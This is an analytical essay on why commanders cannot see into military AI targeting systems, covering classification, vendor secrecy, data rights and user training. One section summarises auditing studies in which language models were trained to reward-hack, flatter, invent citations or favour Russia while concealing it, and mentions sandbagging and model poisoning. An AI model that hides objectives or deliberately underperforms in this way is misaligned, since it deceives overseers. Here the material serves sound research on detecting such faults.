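To measure how one image affected Site 4's score, engineers would have to fine-tune the model again without that image and compare the two scores. They would have to repeat this for each of the 40,000 images, and the results could still mislead them. Suppose 300 nearly identical photographs led the model to associate launchers with tracks in the snow. Removing any one would change almost nothing, but removing all 300 might change the score a great deal. An engineer who tested them one at a time would conclude that none mattered. Statistical methods can estimate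 an image's influence without retraining, but an estimate of thousands of tiny effects is much less useful than a note about one report.

A description of the training data as a whole is more practical. It could give the number of images, when and where satellites took them, and which conditions they rarely show, as ICD 206's summary does for a set of reports. It could also have a lower classification than the images. It would help the commander understand the model's design and guess at its limits, but because it would be identical for all twelve sites, it would contain no information about the evidence for Site 4 in particular.

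### What is known about models tuned on military data

Little public information exists about models trained on classified data. In March 2026, The Decoder described a plan for such training that would start with unclassified material, like commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. Earlier contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data. By March 2026, some language models were already analysing targets in Iran on classified systems.

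An undated article from AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and intelligence, describes a fuller process. Engineers first tune a model on unclassified military text so that it learns how the armed forces write briefings and requests. They then train it on classified data inside a system with no internet connection. The article uses the present tense, but it reads like promotion and is weak evidence that anyone had trained a model this way.

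The Pentagon has put more commercial models on its classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported agreements with seven companies on 1 May, and the trade site ExecutiveGov later counted eight. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the work done with Claude had moved to other models and that Maven had switched months before, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

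Companies also make military versions of their chatbots for unclassified work. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT Mil handles sensitive but unclassified information, which will not be used to train its models. Running a model on secret documents, adapting a product for soldiers and training a model on secret data are therefore separate steps. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have publicly named a large language model trained on classified data, though some may exist, since a classified project might not be announced.

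A commander told that a model is "military-tuned" should ask what the tuning involved. If it covered only the style of briefings, the model may write like a staff officer but be no more accurate about launchers.

### What vendors cannot see

Classification also keeps information from the companies that make the models. A company can learn about faults in its commercial products from complaints and usage records, then fix them or warn other customers. When a model runs on a classified network, much of that information does not reach the company.

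According to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, one Anthropic official was most worried that the company had not checked whether Claude could reliably compile target lists. Anthropic had no way of knowing how the military used its tools, and found out only afterwards that planners had used them for the American raid into Venezuela on 3 January 2026. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon and had reason to stress these dangers, but a former senior military official made a similar point. He doubted that the leading AI companies could give military units the detailed support needed to understand how the tools behave, and guessed that a company might have one or two people on site, if any.

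Suppose another customer tells the launcher company that its model confuses milk tankers with launchers. The company would warn anyone using the model near farms, but it doesn't know that the army is doing so. The army hasn't noticed the fault because nobody has visited the sites. The commander therefore never gets the warning, even though no rule prevents the commander from reading it.

The Pentagon has reasons for keeping companies at a distance. Michael worried that a rogue developer might poison a model so that it failed or misled its users, and a company that could watch military operations would also be a target for spies. Toh and Mullins write that the agreements that followed the Anthropic dispute appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. But the army could tell a company about faults without giving it any control, by sending a monthly list of errors with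 places and dates removed, like a tearline. The company could reply with warnings.

A model's refusal can also act as a crude warning, since it may be the only sign that a request is outside what the company intended. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, used documents that emerged through a lawsuit to report that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to reliability, so users might not lose much useful information if models refused less often.

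### When a list is more secret than its parts

A combined output can reveal something that none of its inputs reveals alone. Suppose an enemy has fifteen launchers in a valley and obtains an American list of twelve of their sites, compiled from satellite images. Each image might be harmless, but the enemy could compare the list with its own deployments, see which three launchers the Americans had missed and hide the other twelve in the same way.

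The scores could also expose a source. Someone without access to the agent's report who saw Site 2's score on both days could infer that new information about the site had arrived overnight. If the enemy learned this and knew that only four people had passed the covered vehicle, the agent would be in danger.

Originator control makes this worse as software draws on more sources. Under ODNI's guidance, an analytic product that contains any originator-controlled information can go only to people authorised to receive that information, unless the originator approves others. Suppose one report can go to the commander, the analyst and an allied officer, a second to the commander and the analyst, and a third only to the analyst. A list that used all three could go only to the analyst. Adding a source can remove permitted readers but never add any, so the best-supported list may have the fewest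 readers. In practice the rules are looser, because recipients can share within their own organisation and originators can approve further readers in advance.

The guidance was written for reports, and it is hard to apply to a model trained on restricted reports. If the weights count as containing those reports, every answer from the model could go only to people authorised to read all of them. If they don't, an answer might reveal part of a report to someone not authorised to read it. A cautious agency would probably restrict the whole model, and the commander might then lose access to a useful tool because one of its thousands of training files was sensitive.

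### The double black box

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks coined the phrase "double black box" for secret government decisions that rest on unexplained AI. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, which summarises her 2025 book, she argues that this combination makes it harder for Congress, the courts and the public to tell whether a decision was lawful or wise, or who was to blame for a mistake.

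Patel (2025) reviews the book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* and gives examples. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data that trained an algorithm, especially when a contractor did the training. Members of Congress may not know why an AI weapon failed, or whether an intelligence agency used AI to write an important report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

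Deeks proposes that Congress pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modelled partly on the rules for covert action, with reporting requirements and a joint committee on AI. Patel supports more reporting but doubts that the existing models fit. Those models rely on officials reporting separate events, whereas software that supports a headquarters may run continuously. Legislators might also lack the expertise to judge the reports.

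This is mainly a problem for the people who are supposed to check the commander. Deeks writes that those who make the decisions "cannot fully understand how they are made", but her reason is that the algorithms are opaque to their users. That opacity comes from model complexity, and the commander would face it even if nothing were secret. The commander and outside overseers also need different information. A report to Congress next spring won't tell the commander how old the sighting at Site 2 is tonight, and a source descriptor on the commander's screen won't inform the public. Military lawyers and inspectors general are an exception because they work inside the classified system and need both kinds of information.

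### Do clearances already solve the problem?

There is some truth in the objection that classification can't keep much from commanders, because they hold clearances. According to the Fortune article, the vast majority of military work is unclassified, much of it in areas such as personnel, supplies and contracts. Commanders can also ask for a restricted report, and their staff may already be able to read it.

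The objection works well for training data. Letting the commander see the images would not fill any important gap in the commander's understanding, so classification fails the removal test there. The objection mostly works for the army's test results too, because a commander cleared to read them still needs someone to send them and perhaps explain them.

A security clearance doesn't give a commander access to every compartment of live intelligence. The reports that most need protection are often about people close to the enemy, who may also have the best evidence. Even if the originator would agree to share a report, a commander with a minute for each site can't wait 24 hours for permission. A commander who can't see the evidence for Site 2, one of the twelve sites, may bomb an empty barn.

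### Testing the remedies

Wider access would directly address the problem of hidden live sources, and it would settle the question about Site 2. But each additional reader increases the risk that the agent's name will leak, and the commander needs to know how good the evidence is more than who supplied it. Asking permission for each report also takes too long. ODNI's guidance already allows originators to approve a group of users, or a type of use, in advance, so an agency could approve every commander who decides on strikes in a particular area. The guidance requires these approvals to be machine-readable, so the software could apply them automatically.

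Source descriptions would help the commander nearly as much, at less risk. But someone has to write them, and a vague one such as "a reliable source" wouldn't show that the sighting was four days old. Hiding identities can also make one source look like two. If the same agent spoke to two agencies, the commander might see two descriptions and think that one report confirmed the other. Only an analyst who could see both names would be able to spot the duplicate, and they would need to do so before the software counted the reports separately.

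Neither remedy reveals how the model behaves under nets. To find out, the army needs evaluators cleared to see its images and test results. They could run the tests, compare the training images with the terrain where the army plans to use the system, and write a short unclassified or secret warning for commanders, with a sanitised version for the company. Patel backs Deeks's suggestion of an expert oversight board, independent but within the executive branch, with access to classified information. An existing privacy board might serve as a model, but it would need a much larger budget and remit, and Patel notes that the current administration has been cutting oversight staff. Such a board would mainly serve public accountability, so the army would still need its own testers. Those testers would also need the vendor's records, which a clearance doesn't entitle them to see. They would do their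 work before the system is used, so they couldn't assess tonight's report from the agent.

The Pentagon is trying to speed up declassification. In a memo dated 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools developed by the Air Force. According to ExecutiveGov, a limited version must be running within 180 days, by early April 2027. If the trial works, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which first make information secret.

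Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that the program is meant to replace a system in which hundreds of officials can make original classification decisions, many of them with outdated software. This system produces frequent mistakes and too much secrecy, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin, who studies defence AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Lawrence that automation could help with these problems and that unnecessary secrecy can keep information from coalition allies.

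If the army classified its launcher tests or training images out of habit, ACME might speed their release to the company, an ally or an evaluator. It wouldn't lead to the release of the agent's report, which the army has good reason to keep secret. Wallin also warned that the system could make mistakes faster than people do, and that adversaries could piece together secrets from separately declassified facts. That might happen with the launcher list if officials released the twelve images one at a time and nobody checked what they revealed together. An official who accepted ACME's advice on those images would also be relying on a decision aid. The Pentagon did not immediately answer Lawrence's question about which AI models it would use.

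## Proprietary models and vendor control

The launcher company owns its netting tests, and the state never classified them, so no official can declassify them. The company could also withhold several other things, some of which would matter far more to a commander than others.

### What a vendor can withhold

| What the vendor withholds | What it denies the commander | On the launcher list |
|---|---|---|
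| Weights | Design, and limits that independent testers might find | The licence lets the army use the model but not open it |
| Training data | Design, and clues to the limits | Few of the company's images show vehicles under nets |
| Built-in instructions | Design | A chat assistant on the same screen must answer in under 60 words |
| Test results | Limits | Under nets, four in ten reported launchers were something else |
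| Notice of updates | Design, and whether known limits still hold | The scores moved after an overnight update |
| Interface categories | Design, and reading the output | "Launcher" includes trucks carrying spare missiles |

The weights are millions of numbers that the commander can't use directly, but the army's testers can. If the licence allowed it, they could run the model on thousands of classified pictures of nets without telling the company what the pictures showed. The company's training images, like the classified ones, would mostly help specialists, who could see how few of the training images show nets.

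The vendor of a language model, or another firm that builds the model into a product, writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, that the software adds to every question a user types. Suppose the launcher screen has a chat assistant whose system prompt limits answers to 60 words. When the commander asks about Site 2, the assistant might leave out the age of the sighting to stay within the limit, and nothing on the screen would show the omission.

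A vendor can change a model by training it further or by compressing it (quantization), which stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs faster on cheaper hardware. The answers usually change only a little, but that might be enough to rank Site 2 above Site 1. If the vendor doesn't announce the change, the commander may think that new intelligence has come in.

Vendor secrecy has less effect on sourcing, since the intelligence reports belong to the state. But the company's software selects which reports the model receives, and the company may not disclose how. If the software selects only the ten newest reports on a site, the model will not receive an older one that contradicts the sighting at Site 2, even though the analyst could open it.

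### What AI companies disclose

It is hard to establish what suppliers tell the Pentagon in confidence, but researchers have measured what AI companies disclose publicly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models. Several questions match the table above, covering whether a company discloses its system prompt, publishes a change log and says how far it has compressed the model that customers use.

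The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from the index changing its questions for the first time in 2025, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* points out. But some companies also published less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used to train its 2024 model, but disclosed neither a year later. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31.

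Among the companies with Pentagon agreements, xAI scored 14, tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much its test data overlapped with its training data, which matters for judging a model's limits. If the launcher company had tested its model on pictures it had also used for training, a good result might only mean that the model had memorized those pictures.

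IBM scored 95, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, so a company can evidently disclose a lot and still find customers. Wan and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better. The index counts only public disclosures, so a company with a low score might still tell the Pentagon a lot under a confidentiality agreement. A company with a high score might also never have tested its model on nets.

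### Is vendor secrecy the same thing as classification?

| | Classification | Vendor secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the secret | The agency that produced the information | The company |
| Legal basis in the United States | An executive order, backed by criminal law | Trade secret and copyright law, and the licence the buyer accepted |
| Main purpose | To keep information from enemies | To keep information from competitors |
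| Who may lift it | The agency that produced it, or a higher authority | The company, or a court or legislature that orders disclosure |
| Who is shut out | Anyone without a clearance and a need to know, including most of the company's engineers | Anyone without the company's permission, including a commander with every clearance |

Despite the differences in this table, classification and vendor secrecy could still be seen as one source of opacity. In both cases an organisation withholds information that it could give the commander. The two also overlap in defence work, where the Pentagon pays the company, some of the company's staff hold clearances, and a contract can itself be secret. Each organisation can use the other as an excuse to withhold test results from a congressional committee, with the company saying that they are classified and the agency saying that they belong to the company.

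Disclosure is the remedy for both classification and vendor secrecy, and a government that controlled its AI suppliers could treat the two alike. But the US government doesn't control its suppliers. In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic refused because of two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon could stop buying from the company but couldn't make it agree. It might have more success requesting test results than it had with permitted uses, but it would still have to ask, whereas it can declassify its own report on Site 2 whenever it likes.

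The harm from disclosure also differs. Publishing the agent's report could get the agent killed, while sending the netting results to the commander would embarrass the company somewhat and might reduce its sales. The army might then classify the results, as it did its own, and the commander would need a clearance to read them. Before the company released them, even a clearance would not have given the commander access.

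### What the government may do with software it buys

American defence purchasing follows the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the Pentagon's addition to the general federal rules. "Data rights" are what these rules allow the government to do with a supplier's software and technical information. For software that isn't commercial, they depend mainly on who paid to develop it:

- If the government paid for all of it, the government has unlimited rights. It may use, change, copy and publish the software, and let anyone else do the same.
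- If the government and the company shared the cost, the government has government purpose rights. It may share the software with other contractors for government work but not for commercial use. After a period, normally five years, these become unlimited rights.
- If the company paid for all of it, the government has restricted rights. It may run the software on one computer at a time and keep backup copies, but it may show the software to other contractors only in narrow circumstances, such as urgent repairs.

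For commercial software, the government normally accepts the vendor's public licence unless it conflicts with federal law or doesn't meet users' needs. The government can't require the vendor to hand over technical information that the vendor doesn't customarily give the public, except information about changes the government paid for. The government can negotiate for more, but it usually has to pay extra.

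Suppose the launcher company sells nearly the same software to mining firms, which use it to count lorries. The software would probably qualify as commercial, and the army would receive the same licence and user manual as the mining firms. The company has never given those firms its netting results, so the rules don't entitle the army to them either. The commander's lack of information about Site 9 may therefore result from an ordinary purchase in which nobody acted improperly.

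The army paid for the fine-tuning, so it has a better claim to the results than to the original model. Engineers can store these results in a separate file, called an adapter, which holds adjustments to the original weights. The army might have unlimited rights in the adapter but be unable to use it without a licence for the model it adjusts. The rules define computer software in terms of source code, algorithms and similar material but don't mention weights, so lawyers could dispute which category weights fall into.

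A contract can also give the army unlimited rights in source code and training records without requiring the company to deliver them. If the army asks for them ten years later, they may be expensive, or the company may have lost them.

### Who decides what counts as a launcher?

A vendor can affect what a commander sees by choosing the categories its software uses, even if it keeps no facts secret. Kamien (2026), in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, calls these categories and the relations between them an ontology. A command platform takes in satellite images, intercepts and databases, and its ontology determines which combinations of them count as a threat, a unit ready for action or an escalation. Kamien argues that vendors own these definitions as intellectual property and can change them without notice. Once the software flags something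 as a threat, the word appears in briefings and officers debate how to respond, but they rarely debate the definition, which software engineers may have written without much knowledge of the region or of military doctrine.

He gives the example of a platform whose threshold for "pre-crisis signaling" suits one region and one adversary. A different adversary moves its forces in a way that an experienced analyst recognises as preparation for an attack. The platform shows green, but the analyst would rate the situation amber. Because the definition is proprietary, she can't show the commander where the software's assumptions differ from her judgment.

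The launcher list depends on similar choices. Suppose the company's software displays only sites that score at least 0.50. A thirteenth site scored 0.49 last night, so the commander doesn't know it exists. If the company raised the threshold to 0.65 to reduce complaints about false alarms, Site 7, at 0.62, would also disappear from the list. The model, the images and the launcher (if there is one) would be unchanged, but the commander might conclude that the launcher had moved.

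Kamien runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security customers, and he discloses an interest in defence contracts. He cites no documented case of a vendor's category misleading a commander, and his claim that most senior leaders assume the categories follow published doctrine rests on his own experience. The mechanism he describes is still believable, because software needs a threshold and an engineer with a deadline will pick one, even without bad faith.

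US law only partly addresses this problem. Major defence programmes must use a modular open systems approach, in which parts have standard connections so that the government can replace one supplier's part with another's. Kamien welcomes this requirement and says that it also gives the government stronger data rights. But it standardises the connections between programs and not the meaning of their categories, so two platforms can exchange data without error while one counts spare-missile trucks as launchers and the other doesn't. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 created a structure under the Pentagon's chief data officer to set basic standards for ontologies, though Kamien says that it is at an early stage and doesn't yet cover the command platforms that most need it.

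A harder objection is that military authors write doctrine loosely so that officers can adapt it, while software needs exact definitions. Somebody has to choose a precise number, and it isn't obvious that a committee would choose better than an engineer, though it would certainly take longer. Kamien proposes a joint board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and scholars that would approve definitions and keep a reversible record of every change. He also worries that AI coding assistants will merge thresholds or rename categories while tidying a program, too fast for any reviewer to follow, and a board would have the same difficulty.

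The record of changes is the most useful part of the proposal for a commander. If the screen showed "display threshold raised from 0.50 to 0.65 on Tuesday", the commander could ask to see the sites that were no longer displayed, regardless of who had chosen the threshold. Kamien also wants records such as "military facility" to include the date of the last check and an expiry date, so that nobody attacks a building that has since become a school. A vendor that controls the format of its records could leave those dates out.

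### A different model in the same system

In 2026 the Pentagon replaced the language model in systems it was using in a war. On 27 February, one day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline. In March the Pentagon's AI chief said that the department would need more than a month just to begin moving away from the products it was using in operations against Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). A colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marine Corps planned to keep using Maven but without Claude (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*).

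Accounts differ on when the change finished. The Pentagon's technology chief, who said Maven had switched months before September, told Vincent that the remaining classified work would follow by the end of that month. In October the department said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was still in use the week before for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. The technology chief's account of Maven and the BBC's report could both be true if the remaining uses were outside Maven. However, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed how hard it was to remove Claude from Maven, because such tools are "not just plug and play".

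An outsider therefore can't say with confidence which model helped to write a particular intelligence summary in July, for example. Some Maven users knew about the change, since the technology chief described their opinions of the new models. A commander who only read the summary may not have known. Kahn had earlier told Scientific American that Claude appeared only in certain parts of the existing software, and a change to one part of a large system is easy to miss.

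Suppose the chat assistant on the launcher screen has run on one company's model since spring, and officers have learned its habits. When they ask which sites more than one source has confirmed, it counts two reports from the same agent as one source. Then the army installs another company's model, which counts them as two. The screen and the question are the same, but Site 2, which one agent reported twice, now appears among the confirmed sites. The officers' experience with the old model and any tests the army ran on it are now misleading. Someone would have to tell the officers that the model had changed, and they would need to test the new one on the same questions before relying on it.

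The Pentagon replaced Claude for reasons unrelated to the model's accuracy. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a California judge sided with Anthropic on 27 August over the administration's broader restrictions. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to call the company a supply chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems. A contract requiring vendors to announce updates would not have covered this replacement, because the notice had to come from the Pentagon.

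The Pentagon now wants several suppliers. On 31 August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to Google's Gemini on its unclassified portal. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), an official said the department aimed to prevent "AI vendor lock". Competition should make it easier to drop a supplier, and an officer could put the same question to three models and look into any disagreement. But the models could still agree on a wrong answer, because companies train on much of the same public material. Using three proprietary models also means relying on three undisclosed designs instead of one.

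### What access allows auditors to find

Even if a vendor opened its files, auditors might still fail to find a fault. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in the scoring system that rewarded it during training, a behaviour called reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it. Auditors can therefore uncover a concealed objective at least some of the time, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill.

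A later and larger study, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that the researchers could repeat the search many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model whose weights Meta publishes. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering its users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers then trained the versions not to admit to these behaviours when asked.

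In each run the agent examined one version of the model. It could always chat with the model as an ordinary user would, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. Some tools only sent the model unusual inputs, while others read or altered its internal calculations, which requires access to the weights. The agent then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each version with each set of tools.

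With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool that didn't use the model's internals raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second model to write many openings and had the model under examination continue them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. No tool that used the internals did as well. On the versions that were easiest to audit, the internal tools raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On versions with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One internal tool, meant to make the models more honest, often led them to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads.

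The result weakens the idea that the weights are the most important thing for a buyer to ask for. But even the outside tools need more freedom than many customers get. The auditor has to be able to send thousands of odd inputs and bypass the normal chat format, and a vendor could refuse to allow this. In another experiment that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, Taylor and colleagues (2025) found that outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

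The agent was also a fairly small model, and it often misused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simplest form of the plain-text tool, the agent never tried it. Human experts or a better agent might get more from the weights. But the agent had ten guesses, and the researchers admit that behaviours planted by a short burst of training may be easier to find than ones that arise gradually. On the hardest group of versions, the success rate averaged 22.2 per cent across all the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

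Nobody trained the launcher model to hide its trouble with nets, and an auditor could measure the fault by testing the model on photographs of a few hundred vehicles under nets. The auditor would also need permission to publish the results within the army. AuditBench is more relevant to the chat assistant, because an army might worry that a supplier or a saboteur had planted a preference in it that ordinary tests would miss.

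### Testing the remedies

The army could close the gap at Site 9 most directly through a contract with the launcher company. The contract could require the company to supply its test results for each condition, including nets, warn the army before any update, and repeat the tests afterwards. It could also require the company to provide the built-in instructions and the interface's categories, with a log of changes to both. For commercial software, the company must agree to these terms, and even a large Pentagon contract may not persuade the biggest AI companies to share their internal records. The company also can't supply results for tests it never ran. It usually can't see how its model performs on a classified network, and it may choose tests that make the model look good.

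In 2026 the Pentagon's main demand of its AI suppliers was that it be free to use their models for any lawful purpose. A commander with that freedom still doesn't know whether a model works on targets under nets, so the army would have to negotiate for that information separately.

Trusted auditors could check the company's claims. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who both work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, propose in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that systems stay closed to the market but open to trusted government partners under strict contracts. They think companies offer so little transparency because some never make their methods explainable, while others do but keep the methods secret for fear of losing their competitive advantage. The proposal suits the second group, because an auditor can read a company's files without passing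 them to a rival. It helps much less with the first, whose files may contain no explanation. Auditors would also need clearances to test the army's fine-tuned copy.

Under an escrow arrangement, the company deposits its source code, weights or records with an independent third party, which releases them if the company goes bankrupt, breaks the contract or stops supporting the product. This helps the army keep a system running, but the commander learns nothing from the deposit while it stays sealed. Escrow could help more after a strike. If the company deposited each version of the model with its date, an investigator could run the exact version that produced the launcher list, even if the company had replaced it several times since. Investigators who want to know what a language model produced for a headquarters in March 2026 may need that model, which the Pentagon no longer uses.

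The government could also pay for its own model. It would then have unlimited rights and, if the contract required delivery, the training data, the tests and the weights. This removes vendor secrecy more completely than any other option, but it is slow and expensive, and the state would have to compete for engineers with the companies it wanted to stop relying on. Lindelauf and Meerveld warn against relying too much on outside partners but don't favour complete independence from them. A cheaper option is to own only the definitions. If the army wrote down what it counts as a launcher and made every supplier use that definition, it could change suppliers without changing the meaning of the list. Someone would still have to relabel the training images to match, because a model trained on images that label spare-missile trucks as launchers would keep identifying them as launchers.

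### An open-weight model on military servers

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. The army could copy such a model to its own servers, disconnect them from the internet and run it without the developer's knowledge. This would close several of the gaps in the table. The army would write the system prompt and the categories itself, and the model would stay the same until the army changed it. The army's testers could run it on classified pictures of nets as often as they liked, without asking for permission.

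A developer that publishes a model's weights doesn't have to publish the training data, and nobody can fully recover the data from the weights. Three of the most influential open-weight developers, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged 30 on the transparency index, below the overall average. The army might still not know what its model had learned from, how people had labeled that data, or whether the published test scores came from material the model had seen in training. It would have to find the model's limits through its own tests, which would cover only the conditions the testers thought of.

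The weights also don't show whether someone has planted a preference in the model. An American officer would have reason to ask this about models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are Chinese companies. AuditBench is a fair guide because it began with an open-weight model and its agent could use tools that read the weights. The agent still missed the planted behaviour in most of its attempts on the hardest versions.

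Some developers publish more. In September 2026 a university institute in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, a family of six models, with the weights, code, training data and a description of the method, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). The largest has 375 billion weights. The performance claims come from the institute itself, but the army's evaluators could search the training data for military material and check how far it overlapped with a test. Such a release would remove nearly all the vendor secrecy. Evaluators would still have to test the models, and access to the weights alone wouldn't explain why a model gave one answer and not another.

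If the army ran its own model, it would also be responsible for everything a vendor used to do. A service member would write the system prompt, set the display threshold and decide when to fine-tune the model again. If that person changed the threshold without telling the headquarters, Site 7 would disappear from the list just as it would have under the company's software, and the commander would have no vendor to ask for an explanation.

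## Users without technical training

Suppose the army has dealt with classification and vendor secrecy in its launcher software. It runs its own model, its testers have measured the error rates, and the commander has a two-page leaflet listing them. A commander without technical training could still read the whole leaflet and draw the wrong conclusion.

Lack of technical training is the source of opacity if a trained person with the same access would understand what the commander doesn't. A headquarters could test this by showing the leaflet and the screen to an officer who has taken the relevant course, then asking the officer and the commander the same question. If only the officer answers correctly, secrecy and complexity aren't to blame, because both people had the same documents and the same model. If neither answers correctly, sending the commander on the course won't help.

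The test's result depends on what counts as training. The test is most useful if training means instruction that an army could realistically give, lasting days or weeks rather than years. The training also has to cover the system in question, since even a statistician would need the manual to read the launcher scores. If a trained reader with full access still cannot answer a question, the cause is probably the model's complexity.

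Lack of training mainly prevents a commander from interpreting the output and applying the limits that testers have already found. It matters less for sourcing, since any officer can understand a plain description of a source. A short course would not teach the commander why Site 4 scored higher than Site 7.

### What "90 per cent accurate" means

Suppose the army runs the software over a district that contains 1,000 vehicles, and the intelligence staff estimate that 20 of them are launchers. According to the leaflet, the software flags 90 per cent of launchers and 5 per cent of other vehicles. It will therefore flag about 18 of the 20 launchers and 49 of the 980 other vehicles. Launchers will then make up about 18 of the 67 flagged vehicles, or 27 per cent.

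A briefing slide might shorten the leaflet to "90 per cent accurate". An untrained commander could easily think each flagged vehicle is 90 per cent likely to be a launcher and expect about 60 launchers among the 67. That is three times as many as the staff think are in the district. A commander who struck all 67 would hit 49 vehicles that weren't launchers.

The mistake is to confuse the share of launchers that the software flags with the share of flagged vehicles that are launchers. Several different percentages could appear on the slide, and all of them would be correct:

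| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of launchers does the software flag? | 90 per cent |
| What share of all 1,000 vehicles does it sort correctly? | 94.9 per cent |
| What share would it sort correctly if it never flagged anything? | 98 per cent |
| What share of flagged vehicles are launchers? | 27 per cent |

Only the last answer tells the commander how far to trust a flag. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of launchers among all the vehicles before the software looks at them:

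share of flags that are right = (base rate × share of launchers flagged) ÷ (share of all vehicles flagged)

Here that is (0.02 × 0.90) ÷ 0.067, or 0.27. The same software with the same error rates would give very different results elsewhere:

| Launchers among 1,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27 per cent |
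| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67 per cent |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95 per cent |

A commander who used the software near a missile depot, where half of the vehicles were launchers, would learn to trust its flags. If the unit then moved to the district with 20 launchers, the commander would trust the flags far too much, even though the software was the same.

Base rates also affect how to interpret a known limit, such as the company's finding that four in ten of its model's flags under nets were wrong. Suppose the company tested 100 launchers and 100 other vehicles, and the model flagged 90 of the launchers and 60 of the others. If every vehicle in the district were under a net, the model would flag 18 launchers and 588 other vehicles, so only about 3 per cent of its flags would be right. A commander who took the company's result to mean that six in ten flags are right would overestimate their accuracy by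 a factor of about 20, even with the full test report.

A trained reader would also know to check the 67 vehicles against a source that makes different mistakes. Suppose the army has a radar that has the same error rates as the image software but makes its mistakes independently. The radar would flag about 16 of the 18 launchers and only two or three of the 49 other vehicles, so nearly nine in ten of the vehicles flagged by both would be launchers. The army would miss about two more launchers as a result. A second image model trained on similar pictures would be a much worse check, because it might mistake the same milk tankers for launchers.

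The commander had access to all the information in the example, so it passes the trained-person test. If the leaflet had left out the 5 per cent figure because the vendor refused to release it, no amount of training would have given the commander the answer, and the source of opacity would have been vendor secrecy.

### Experiments on knowledge and reliance

People show automation bias when they rely on software more than its record justifies, and algorithm aversion when they reject it despite a good record. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how both vary with people's background in AI. Their sample was about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

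Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, or that both were still under way.

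Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI using quiz questions, experience with programming and AI products, and how much the person had heard about the subject. People with the lowest scores had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing an answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. When background was measured only by how much people had heard about AI from friends, the news and other sources, the chance rose more steeply, from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent.

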